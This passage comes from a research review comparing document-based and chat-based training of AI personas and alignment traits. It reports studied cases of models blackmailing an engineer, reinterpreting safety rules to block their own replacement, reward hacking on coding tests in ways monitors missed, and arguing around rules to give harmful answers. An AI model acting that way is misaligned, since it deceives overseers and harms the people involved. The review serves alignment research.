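The experiment changed more than the reasons, though. According to their full account, Kutasov and colleagues sampled new responses under a different prompt, although a shorter account describes rewriting the original responses to include deliberation about values. New responses can also differ in length, tone and what the assistant does after refusing. In one published example from the best set, the assistant refuses to falsify performance data, then plans to document the situation, object to the criteria it is being judged by, and raise the matter through proper channels.

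In the same response, the assistant calls itself "explicitly opposed to deception", which is close to the wording of the deleted instruction. So some of the better demonstrations also contained first-person descriptions of the assistant. The weaker demonstrations also contained some reasons. In the fishing-boat example, which Claude wrote without an extra instruction, the assistant says that sabotage would compromise its integrity. The two sets differ in how much the assistant reasons and in what it says about itself.

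The number of transcripts doesn't explain the result, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set. The replies could still differ in length, and longer replies contain more tokens that count toward the training loss.

### Advice that carried over to action

The honeypots in the training data closely resembled those in the test, so success on the test gave little evidence of how the model would behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a data set called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

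In a randomly chosen transcript, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks about automated defences that need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network. The architect wonders whether to raise this limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number and explains why people who know the grid should decide. It also suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

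Claude produced the data in six steps:

1. It broke Anthropic's constitution into smaller parts and drew out principles that bear on the problem, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest.
2. It invented scenarios that would test each principle.
3. It drafted a system prompt and a user's message for each scenario.
4. It revised these to make them more realistic, for example by removing users' habit of introducing themselves by name.
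5. It answered the user with a relevant part of the constitution temporarily in the system prompt.
6. A new instance of Claude read the transcript alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on each data set and ran the same honeypot tests:

| Training data | Size | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
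| Honeypot refusals, no extra instruction | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypot refusals, best instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Honeypot refusals, best instruction, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | not given | 19% |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The assistant in the training chats used no tools and faced no threat to itself, yet the trained model behaved better as an agent with tools that faced such threats. It also had a better overall score for misaligned behaviour than the models trained on either size of honeypot set, and the best score overall, on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. Training on chats can therefore give a model a trait that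 holds in unfamiliar situations, if the content of the chats is good enough.

Leaving out the final rewrite removed most of the benefit. The data was still in chat format, so format can't explain the gap between 1% and 19%. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either, because Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, which could mean adding reasons, changing the advice or removing a bad suggestion.

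The answers before the rewrite came from a model that already had part of the constitution in its prompt, and training on them barely helped. In the honeypot experiment, though, an extra instruction in the prompt was enough to cut misconduct to 3%. The results don't conflict, because the advice data was much smaller and used a different instruction. But they suggest that a statement of values in the prompt doesn't reliably produce good training data.

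More deliberation isn't enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that decided to blackmail an engineer over an affair. It called this an ethical grey area but went ahead because it considered its goal more important. After training on difficult advice, a model in the same scenario considered five options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. Both models weighed ethics against their goal, but the trained model gave ethics more weight.

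Anthropic's released models fit the finding that the advice data carries over better than the honeypots, though they are weaker evidence. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. On *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate test of agentic misalignment, about 7% of Sonnet 4.5's responses were misaligned, against 0.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ in many other ways, so the honeypots may not be the reason. Anthropic later reported concerning model behaviour in other simulated deployments, so a model that rarely misbehaves on honeypots may still misbehave elsewhere.

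Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also found broad effects from practice in specific situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they trained on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits, and they report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training. However, they used reinforcement learning rather than training on demonstrations.

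### Explaining the rules or adding more of them

A developer writing a specification for an assistant can state rules or explain them. The risk-aversion study found that the wording of a description affects the result even when the training format stays the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested explanations directly by comparing three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they require. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third replaced these explanations with many subrules under each rule, which made it as long as the second.

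For each specification, the researchers trained Qwen models on documents about it and then on chats that followed it and included the assistant's reasoning. All three specifications got the same amount of training text. Both longer specifications led to less agentic misalignment than the rules alone.

The researchers also looked for policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For instance, a model might treat a rule about protecting company data as grounds for blocking its own replacement. The table shows how often they found it:

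| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations did more than subrules to prevent self-serving readings of the rules, and length can't explain the difference. Explaining a rule's purpose may make it harder for a model to use the rule against that purpose. The advantage was large on Qwen2.5 but only two percentage points on Qwen3, where there was little misuse to prevent. Policy misuse is also a measure of how a model argues, so it misses harm that a model does without appealing to a rule. Since subrules reduced misconduct too, some of the benefit of a fuller specification may come from detail rather than reasons.

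Each specification shaped both the documents and the chats, so this experiment doesn't show where the explanations need to be. In the same study, training on documents and then chats worked better than training only on chats with reasoning, even when the chats after the documents contained no reasoning. Reasons in the documents may therefore make up for missing reasons in the chats, although the extra stage of training could also have helped.

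On Qwen3-32B, document training reduced the number of demonstration chats needed by about 60-fold when the chats had no reasoning, but only about 10-fold when they included it. With enough chats that included reasoning, the model without document training caught up, though by then both were so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish them. This would be expected if the documents helped partly by supplying reasons.

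The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Baines and colleagues retested models that Li and colleagues had released, all of them trained on chats with reasoning. Adding documents reduced misconduct only slightly in Qwen3-32B, from 14.0% to 10.7%, but greatly in Qwen2.5-32B, from 47.9% to 3.3%.

### Training that worked without explanations

Models can pick up some traits from examples that contain no reasons. Wu and colleagues trained models on brief reactions to everyday events, using automated screening to reject any reply in which the speaker explained their own thinking. The models still picked up beliefs from these reactions.

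The researchers also checked whether the models were relying on replies that gave the belief away. They rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each reply and trained separate models on the easier and harder halves. The harder half's overall effect was 4.3 percentage points smaller, but relative to its effect on the trained kind of question, it carried over to other kinds about as well as the easier half's. A model can therefore generalise a belief that the training text neither states nor justifies. However, these models only had to choose among prepared replies, which is much less demanding than giving up a goal to avoid blackmailing someone.

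Reasons also made little difference in a test of competence. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) compares two versions of an agent trained on simulated household tasks. One learned only corrected actions, and the other also learned reasoning that another model had rewritten to support those actions. On unfamiliar tasks, the version trained only on actions succeeded 43.4% of the time and the version also trained on reasoning 42.9%, up from 25.7% before training. Household tasks can be completed without knowing anyone's motives, so reasons may add less there than in a moral dilemma.

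In documents, an explanation may be a poor replacement for an example. Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of their shipping charter with general descriptions, which still explained what the clauses were for. According to one memo, for example, favouring a crew with more recent deferrals recognises its readiness for work. The writer was also instructed to make the dispatcher's purpose clear in both kinds of document. Yet the descriptions improved compliance less than the worked examples did, which is evidence against the idea that documents work only because of the reasons in them.

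### Separating format from reasons

Researchers could separate the two factors with four arms, giving each format a version with reasons and a version without:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A reviewer reports that Calder withdrew a correct answer | The reviewer adds that Calder did so because users should have the last word |
| Chat | Calder withdraws the answer | Calder withdraws the answer and says that users should have the last word |

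Let $D_1$ and $D_0$ be the rates of deference in new situations after training on documents with and without reasons, and let $C_1$ and $C_0$ be the same rates for chats. The usual comparison is between documents with reasons and chats without them, which mixes the two effects:

$$D_1 - C_0 = \underbrace{\frac{(D_1 - C_1) + (D_0 - C_0)}{2}}_{\text{average effect of format}} + \underbrace{\frac{(D_1 - D_0) + (C_1 - C_0)}{2}}_{\text{average effect of reasons}}.$$

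Suppose that Calder defers in 50% of new situations after training on documents with reasons, 30% after documents without them, 55% after chats with reasons and 25% after chats without them. The usual comparison, between documents with reasons and chats without them, shows a 25-point advantage for documents. But documents score 5 points lower than chats when both include reasons and 5 points higher when neither does, so the average effect of format is zero. Including reasons increases deference by 20 points in documents and 30 in chats, an average of 25, which accounts for the whole advantage.

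Published work has made some version of each comparison, but with different traits, models and tests:

| Comparison | Closest published result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with and without reasons | Honeypot refusals with more reasoning led to 3% misconduct, against 15% (Kutasov and colleagues) | The replies differed in more than their reasons, and both sets contained some |
| Documents with and without reasons | Explanations reduced misconduct and policy misuse (Li and colleagues) | The chats that followed changed too |
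| Documents and chats, both with reasons | Documents about Claude's constitution taught its content better than the same text as chat (Kutasov and colleagues) | The chats described values without showing conduct, and the tests measured knowledge and stated views |
| Documents and chats, both without reasons | Reactions had about twice the effect as the model's own replies as on a worksheet in Llama-3.1-8B (Wu and colleagues) | A worksheet is not an article about the assistant |

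The evidence is strongest for the chat comparison, because its two sets of transcripts used the same model, type of scenario and behavioural test. The two results on documents and chats point in opposite directions, but one measures what a model knows about its values and the other how far a belief spreads. Neither shows which format would lead to better conduct if both formats gave the same reasons.

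The subtitle of *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains in alignment to "content presence". According to Baines and colleagues, the effects were positive in several settings, but weaker when models had to resist pressure or faced a conflict after chat training. This supports the view that the content of midtraining documents matters. To show that content matters more than format, researchers would also need to test the same constitutional content in chats. To credit reasons in particular, they would need a comparison with documents that state the same values without explaining them.

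A reason often states the rule as well, so either all four arms should state the rule or none should. For example, "I gave way because users should have the last word" explains why Calder yielded and also implies that it will yield again. The researcher should add the reason to an existing reply instead of generating a new one, and add a neutral sentence of the same length in the matching arm without reasons. Without the neutral sentence, any benefit might come from the extra text. In the experiment on boxed answers, an irrelevant remark changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

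Swapping the reasons would be an even more informative test. One set of chats could have Calder yield because users know their own affairs best, and another because arguing wastes time. The first reason gives Calder no grounds to yield about the Danube, while the second applies to any long dispute. If models trained on the two sets yield in different situations, they have learned from the content of the reasons. If they yield in the same situations, the reasons may have helped only by making the replies longer or more thoughtful in tone.

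## Which personas hold up under pressure?

A developer needs a trait to last as well as to appear. An assistant that is blunt with one user may soften when another complains, and a later round of training may remove its bluntness altogether. Researchers have studied four kinds of pressure, each with its own way of scoring:

| Pressure | Example for a blunt assistant | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| A user who keeps pushing back | Over several turns, a user complains that its feedback is harsh | Share of conversations in which the trait survives |
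| An instruction to drop the persona | A user tells it to stop role-playing | How often a judge or classifier still recognises the persona |
| A move from chat to tool use | It reviews a report and files its comments through a tool | How often the trait shows in its actions or in what it writes |
| Further training | The developer finetunes it on tactful replies | The same test before and after |

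Calder's deference is hard to test by having a user order it to stop deferring, because obeying that order is also deference.

A score under pressure means little without the model's installed strength. A model that showed the trait in 20% of replies to begin with can lose only 20 points, so it may look steadier than one that falls from 90% to 60%. Pressure also changes models that never had the trait, since complaints about harsh feedback would make almost any assistant gentler. It therefore helps to ask how much of its lead over a control the trained model keeps:

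$$K = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $s$ is the trained model's score and $c$ is the score of a control that faces the same pressure. A value of 1 means the trained model kept its whole lead, and 0 means it lost the whole lead.

### Telling the assistant to drop the act

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to have 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a remorseful one and one that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona.

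The training had two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model answered users' questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own. This is a form of context distillation that pairs each demonstration with a counterexample.

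In the second stage, each distilled model wrote its own training data. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography. A nonchalant Llama model wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. Each model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers then finetuned each distilled model on its own 12,000 transcripts.

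To test the personas, they took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. A classifier then assigned each reply to one of the 11 personas. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of replies assigned to a persona that really came from it) with recall $R$ (the share of a persona's replies that the classifier recognised):

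$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Guessing would score about 0.09.

For comparison, the researchers also produced the personas without training. Personas from a system prompt broke easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards a trait, held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models had the highest average scores, and those trained with both stages did better than those trained with distillation alone.

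A model that follows instructions well should drop a prompted role when a user tells it to, which is part of why system prompts fail. The classifier measures how recognisable a persona is, and exaggeration makes a persona easier to recognise, so the F1 scores may overstate how well steering works. Steered replies were sometimes so exaggerated that they stopped making sense. A language model judging coherence preferred the fully trained models' replies to the steered ones 78% to 94% of the time.

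### What did the self-descriptions add?

The distilled models learned their personas only from demonstrations, while the final models also trained on descriptions of themselves. Comparing the two checkpoints therefore partly tests whether the training format matters.

Maiya and colleagues compared them in a second test, where the pressure came from the conversation so far. The original model, without any character training, wrote the first reply. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. These are the F1 scores for the second reply:

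| Checkpoint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation, then self-descriptions and self-conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage helped every model, but the descriptions may not be the reason. The final models had trained on 12,000 more transcripts, and no model was given 12,000 more demonstrations instead for comparison. The self-descriptions also demonstrate the persona, since a nonchalant model writes a nonchalant biography. And the ten-turn conversations gave the models practice at staying in character after the first reply, which is what this test requires. Training one model on the biographies and similar texts, and another on the conversations, would help separate these effects.

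The two checkpoints may also have differed before any pressure. In May 2026, an independent replication measured the final models on ordinary first replies and found F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. Those are close to the scores in the table, so the out-of-character first reply seems to have barely lowered the final models' scores. The distilled models need the same check. If their scores on ordinary replies were also between 0.66 and 0.84, the out-of-character reply didn't lower them either, and the second stage made the personas stronger but no more resistant to pressure.

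### The same personas in emails

The replication tested the models in tool use as well as chat. The tool-use test covered ten of the personas, leaving out the malicious one, whose weights have restricted access. Each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools, a task from a user and simulated results for its tool calls, and it continued until it sent an email. The same classifier then evaluated the body of the email.

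| Checkpoint | F1 on emails, range over the three models |
|---|---|
| Original model | About chance |
| Distillation only | 0.18–0.26 |
| Both stages | 0.29–0.55 |

For the final models, F1 fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 in emails. The personas were much harder to recognise in emails, though most were still recognisable above chance. The second stage helped here too, but it is again unclear why.

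The switch to tool use also changed what the assistant was writing, from chat replies to emails. An assistant has good reason to keep its sarcasm out of an email it writes for somebody else, and might do the same if a user asked for the email in an ordinary chat. The classifier was also trained on chat replies, so it could miss a persona that a human reader would notice in an email. The replication did not include emails written in chat, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the tools.

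Most of these personas also concern the model's manner. The risk-averse agents that Dhoot and colleagues trained from a constitution chose just as cautiously when using a tool as when answering in text. A trait that governs choices may carry over to tool use better than a tone of voice does, but the two studies used different models and measures.

### A few conflicting examples

Further training can remove a trait even when nearly all the new data agrees with it. Baines and colleagues showed this with their shipping trade, where the standard finetuning data fitted both the charter and the lowest price. For the stress test, they changed 2% of the examples to favour whichever rule the documents had opposed. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of documents:

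| Documents | Choice measured | All examples fit both rules | 2% favour the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | Charter's crew | 90% | 13% |
| Unrelated (control) | Charter's crew | 37% | 5% |
| About profit | Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |
| Unrelated (control) | Cheapest crew | 55% | 9% |

Only the charter-trained model lost ground against its control, although both trained models seem to collapse. Its lead shrank from 53 points to 8, so $K$ is about 0.15. The profit-trained model led its control by 37 points in both columns, so its $K$ is 1. The paper describes the profit-trained model as following the charter after the change, but it chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew (46% against 38%).

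This was the only clear case of resistance, and it comes from one training run. The two larger Gemma 3 models lost nearly all of the lead, whichever rule the documents had taught. More documents hardly helped. With a billion tokens about the charter instead of 190 million, GLM-4.5-Air still followed it only 17% of the time after the conflicting examples.

The scale also affects $K$, because scores near zero leave little room for a lead in percentage points. In log-odds, the charter-trained model kept 38% of its lead, compared with 15% in percentage points. That is still a large loss, but smaller than the fall from 90% to 13% suggests.

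Tie-breaking partly explains how 164 examples could outweigh so many documents. Without those examples, the charter and "choose the cheapest crew" fitted the finetuning set equally well, and the documents settled which one the model followed. Once the 164 examples favour price, the price rule fits the whole set, while the charter fits only 98% of it. A developer's chat data would seldom leave two motives so evenly balanced. But tie-breaking can't be the whole explanation. In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured price, so neither rule fitted everything, and most of the documents' effect still disappeared.

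How much of the trait remained depended on the price of the charter's crew, which averaged about one and a half times that of the cheapest crew. Without conflicting examples, the charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised its price, but with them it chose that crew less and less often.

### Statements that outlast the behaviour

The conflicting examples reversed the charter-trained model's choices of crew but hardly affected what it said. Baines and colleagues quizzed the model on the charter's clauses, asked how it would choose a crew, and posed dilemmas between a rule and a profit. It scored about the same with and without the conflicting examples, so a self-report probe would not have detected the reversal.

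The training data helps explain this. The assistant's replies contained little more than the name of a crew, so the model practiced choosing a crew but not explaining the choice. Conflicting examples in which the assistant argued for profit might have changed the model's statements as well as its choices.

Getting a model to act on this knowledge again was also hard. Reminding a 27-billion-parameter model to follow the charter by name had no significant effect. It followed the charter more only when the prompt included the full rules.

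Changing the training method had a similar effect without any conflicting examples. When the researchers used RL, rewarding only choices that fitted both rules, a charter-trained Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning was only 8 percentage points above its control. Both usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow the options, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers aren't sure whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

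Described rules can also fade when later training leaves them out. A separate experiment trained models on documents describing an invented programming language, then on chat examples that showed only half of the tested rules. GLM-4.5-Air used the other half in 75% of the relevant tests before the chat training and in 50% after two passes through 1,024 examples. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model fell from 48% to 9%. These rules are coding conventions rather than traits, but a persona with many traits faces the same problem if its chat data shows only a few.

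### Do documents protect demonstrations?

Two experiments by Baines and colleagues tested different kinds of training under the same pressure. One compared charter documents with and without worked examples, using a 12-billion-parameter model. With the standard finetuning data, the model followed the charter 65% of the time after documents with examples, 37% after documents that only described the practice, and 22% after unrelated text. With 2% conflicting data, the three figures were 9%, 7% and 8%. Because all three fell to about the same level, the result can't show which kind of document would have had the more lasting effect under milder pressure.

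The other experiment is more informative. The researchers repeated the agentic misalignment experiment by Li and colleagues, comparing demonstrations alone with documents followed by the same demonstrations. They then replaced some of the assistant's replies with replies that violated the specification. These are the rates of misconduct for Qwen2.5-32B, which started at 67%:

| Training | No replies replaced | 2% replaced |
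|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 44% | 65% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 6% | 31% |

Demonstrations alone had reduced misconduct by 23 points, but only 2 points of that reduction remained after the bad replies. With the documents, 36 points of a 61-point reduction remained. Even so, the combined model was back at 67% misconduct once a fifth of the replies were bad. Li and colleagues had reported a slower rise in misconduct, though their combined model started that test at about 50% and had less room to get worse.

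The combined model was much better behaved to begin with, so it could have resisted simply because its persona was stronger from the start. The comparison on Qwen3-32B is fairer because the two arms started only about 3 points apart, which nearly matches them on strength. The combined model did better at every share of bad replies tested. It got worse slowly, returning to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the replies were bad. However, the combined model had an extra stage of training, and neither arm trained on documents alone.

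### Reinforcement learning for and against the persona

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of documents about Claude's constitution lasts through RL. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

1. generic chat training only
2. constitution documents, then generic chat training
3. constitution documents, then high-quality chats about avoiding harm
4. constitution documents, then high-quality chats about the model's values and beliefs

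All four versions then went through RL in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions trained on documents and good chat data kept their lead throughout RL on tests of agentic misalignment, questions about the constitution and an automated alignment assessment. The researchers report that the earlier training and RL reinforced each other.

This RL rewarded the kind of behaviour the constitution calls for, and misconduct fell during it even in the version with only generic chat training. This is good evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't erase what the documents taught, but it doesn't show what happens when the reward favours the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. The experiment also can't compare the formats, because no version had the good chat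 data without the documents.

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b models on a constitution of five rules, using documents, chat and RL, then directly rewarded the opposite behaviour in further rounds of RL. One round rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was written as a maths problem. After 60 steps of this round, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

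The rule against harm may have contributed little even to the delay, since a model whose constitution omitted that rule resisted for about as long.

The character-trained models differed more in how they justified their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Only 34% of the original model's harmful answers included such an argument, and it often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem. The character-trained models had retained their rules, as the charter-trained ones had, but had learned to argue around them. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore their refusals.

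In another round, the models trained on coding environments where they could cheat. Afterwards they cheated on new coding tasks with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of bug-fixing tasks, monitors caught fewer of their hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

The persona lasted better in behaviour that the training didn't reward. On short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. The maths training barely increased how often they lied, but it made the original model lie more. A preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both rounds of training, but a preference for American companies often faded, even when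 the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution.

The reasons the constitution gave for its rules made little difference. One version gave no reasons, another said the rules bound the model because they were in its constitution, and a third derived them from American interests. Models trained on each version gave in to pressure about equally. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explanations reduce self-serving readings of the rules. But America's lead in AI is an odd reason to avoid harm, and a model might follow a rule for longer if the reason for it concerned the people at risk.

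The pressure was also extreme. Half of the prompts in the maths training carried the trigger, and every coding environment in the other round was open to cheating. Each constitution had only one character-training run, on one 20-billion-parameter model.

Every model had learned from both documents and chat, so the study can't show which kind of training failed to hold up. It mentions related work by Colognese and Ward, who trained models against cheating with SFT alone and then rewarded cheating. The models that learned to cheat also made more excuses, so the excuses don't seem to depend on training with documents.

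### Has anyone tested equally strong models?

Nobody seems to have applied the same pressure to a description-trained model and a demonstration-trained model whose personas were equally strong to begin with. AuditBench trained both kinds of model not to confess, but before that training one group confessed over five times as often as the other. Google DeepMind's five-turn audits of Gemini 3 Flash covered both kinds of training but did not match the personas for strength. So there is no good evidence yet that either format by itself produces a more durable persona.

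A direct test would start with two models, one trained by description and one by demonstration, that are both blunt in, say, 60% of new situations. The researcher would finetune copies of each, and of a control without the trait, on chats in which 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the replies are tactful where a blunt assistant would be frank. The result for each format would be the share of tactful replies at which the model's lead in bluntness over the control falls by half. The test needs small steps because the 2% that Baines and colleagues used was enough to remove most of the differences they wanted to measure.

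The format of the pressure may also affect the result. Tactful chats resemble the demonstration model's training data, so they may overwrite what it learned more directly, while leaving what the other model learned from articles largely intact. A second version of the test should therefore use articles that describe the assistant as tactful. If each model loses its persona sooner when exposed to text like its own training data, neither format is more durable in general, and a developer would need to know which kind of text the model will encounter next.

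## What else differs between the two kinds of training?

The two arms may differ in ways that have little to do with describing or demonstrating, even when a researcher gives them the same training budget, puts the same reasons into both kinds of text, and picks two models that show the trait equally strongly. Documents and chats differ in writing style, usually enter training at different points, and often attach the trait to different characters. Researchers may also work harder on one arm, or score both with a test that suits only one.

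### Habits in the training text

Language models write the text for both kinds of training, and that text is repetitive. The Gemini model that asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" had learned from examples that were each reasonable but too similar. Google DeepMind attributes such failures to training data in which every question calls for the trait. The model can't learn from that data when to show the trait, because always showing it fits the examples equally well.

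Overuse of the trait favours the demonstration arm on any test that only checks whether the trait appears. It may begin with the prompted model that writes the demonstrations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, their trained models showed it 0.14% of the time on average. Models given only a prompt instruction showed it up to 12.5% of the time, even after the researchers had revised the wording. A fair comparison therefore needs test prompts on which the trait would be out of place.

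The Google DeepMind team built a three-step check for repeated patterns. A language model reads batches of transcripts and lists what recurs, the team merges the lists, and a second pass counts each pattern across a larger sample. The team used the check after its chat-trained model did worse than expected on the test in which a simulated client tries to get the model to confirm delusions. Many training replies opened by validating the user's feelings, which could plausibly lead a model to accept whatever the user says next.

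To test this, the team removed every chat with such an opening and retrained. It did the same for replies that directly agree or disagree with the user in the first sentence. Each pattern had appeared in over 20% of the chats.

| Pattern removed from the training chats | Rate in the model's replies, all chats | Rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the first sentence | 52% | 41% |
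| Emotional validation at the start | 26% | 20% |

All three chat-trained models had about the same delusion scores, which were much better than those of a model trained without the synthetic chats. So a model can pick up a style that doesn't affect the score researchers are watching. The experiment is weaker evidence that emotional openings are harmless, because removing them from the data lowered their rate in the model's replies by only six points.

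Training documents can also contain unwanted patterns. In the team's early midtraining data, a character often criticised Gemini, then realised and admitted that Gemini had been right. The team suspects that this plot sent a muddled signal, and it banned the plot from later documents. It also thinks that training on documents passes on fewer unwanted formatting habits than training on chats. This is plausible, since a model tested in chat has little occasion to reproduce the plot of a blog post.

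The subject of training documents can affect a model more lastingly than their style does. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared the models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained with the original model. They measured how each model's internal activations on ordinary web passages differed from the original's, and translated the difference into words. After training on documents containing false facts about baking, 22.5% of those words related to the training objective, compared with none after training on transcripts containing the same false facts. For a quirk about Italian food, the figures were 4.6% for documents and 0.2% for transcripts. If a subject is this active on unrelated text, it may also come up more readily when a researcher asks the model an open question about itself, which would favour the document-trained models on self-report.

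Mixing in unrelated text is a common remedy, but it has effects of its own. Wang and colleagues trained another set of models to make biased medical judgements and added general chat data to some of them. In all six comparisons, the addition made the model's reasoning on maths problems easier to tell from the original model's. With one chat collection, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bullet lists, up from 1.5%. Adding chats to one arm and web text to the other introduces a new difference between them.

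Running the same pattern check on both data sets will catch some of these problems. Producing each arm's data in two ways is a stronger control. Szablewski and colleagues did this for the submarine quirk, changing how they generated the data while holding the training method and the strength of the quirk fixed. In most cases, the change made the quirk harder to detect with tools that inspect a model's internals, by varying amounts. With only one data pipeline per format, researchers could not separate a difference like this from an effect of format.

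### A damaged model can look well behaved

A model that has lost the ability to call a tool can look like one that refuses on principle. The Google DeepMind team saw this in chat-trained models and in finished assistants that it had trained on documents. This damage raises the more damaged arm's scores on tests of restraint and lowers them on tests where the trait requires the model to act.

Both arms of the comparison have to start from the same model. If one starts from a base model and the other from a finished assistant, the first still has to learn chat skills, while the second could lose them. Any later chat training has to match too. The Google DeepMind team found it much safer to mix synthetic chats into ordinary chat data, because finetuning a finished model on synthetic chats alone was more likely to cause strange behavioural collapse. Researchers can also add a harmless version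 of each test. If the test offers a chance to leak a file by email, the harmless version is a request to email an ordinary meeting note. A model can get credit for declining to send the file only if it sends the note.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports a few weeks of exploratory tests on published models that researchers had deliberately trained to have unusual traits, including the AuditBench models and the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained from constitutions. Most kept their general knowledge but became worse at following precise instructions, and almost all became less consistent in their stated preferences. One Qwen model formatted its reasoning correctly every time before AuditBench's researchers trained it to defer to users, but only 56% of the time afterwards.

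An AuditBench developer replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. The developer added that the team's main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter found most of the evidence weak, because a model trained to be poetic or humorous would be expected to follow exact instructions less well. That seems right for some of the personas, but it doesn't do much to defend a comparison of training formats, because a trait that interferes with a benchmark will interfere more in whichever arm learned the trait more thoroughly.

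Wang and colleagues come closest to directly comparing the damage done by the two kinds of training. Szablewski and colleagues had trained the same quirks into a finished one-billion-parameter chat model through either transcripts or documents, tuned to similar strength. Wang and colleagues scored the quality of each model's ordinary chat out of 10. The original model scored 5.34.

| Quirk and data | Transcripts | Documents |
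|---|---|---|
| False baking facts | 5.14 | 5.24 |
| False baking facts, plus unrelated text | 3.85 | 5.15 |
| Italian food | 4.56 | 4.84 |
| Italian food, plus unrelated text | 3.79 | 3.67 |

The margins of error are about half a point, so the two formats did similar damage when used alone. These results don't support the idea that documents are especially harmful to a finished assistant, although a larger model or a larger set of documents might behave differently. The rows with unrelated text are harder to interpret because the transcripts were paired with chats that contained many duplicates, while the documents were paired with web text. Duplicates can't be the whole explanation, because the score for Italian food was also lower with web text.

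If one arm is more damaged, researchers can try to repair it by averaging its weights with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the trained model, and at $q = 0$ the original. Wang and colleagues tried it on a model with an age bias in its treatment choices. As $q$ fell from 1, accuracy on general medical questions recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. The bias stayed as frequent down to $q = 0.8$, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to meet their threshold. They had installed this bias by preference training rather than by documents or ordinary transcripts. A researcher who used the method to equalise two arms would have to remeasure the trait's strength afterwards.

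### Before or after the assistant exists

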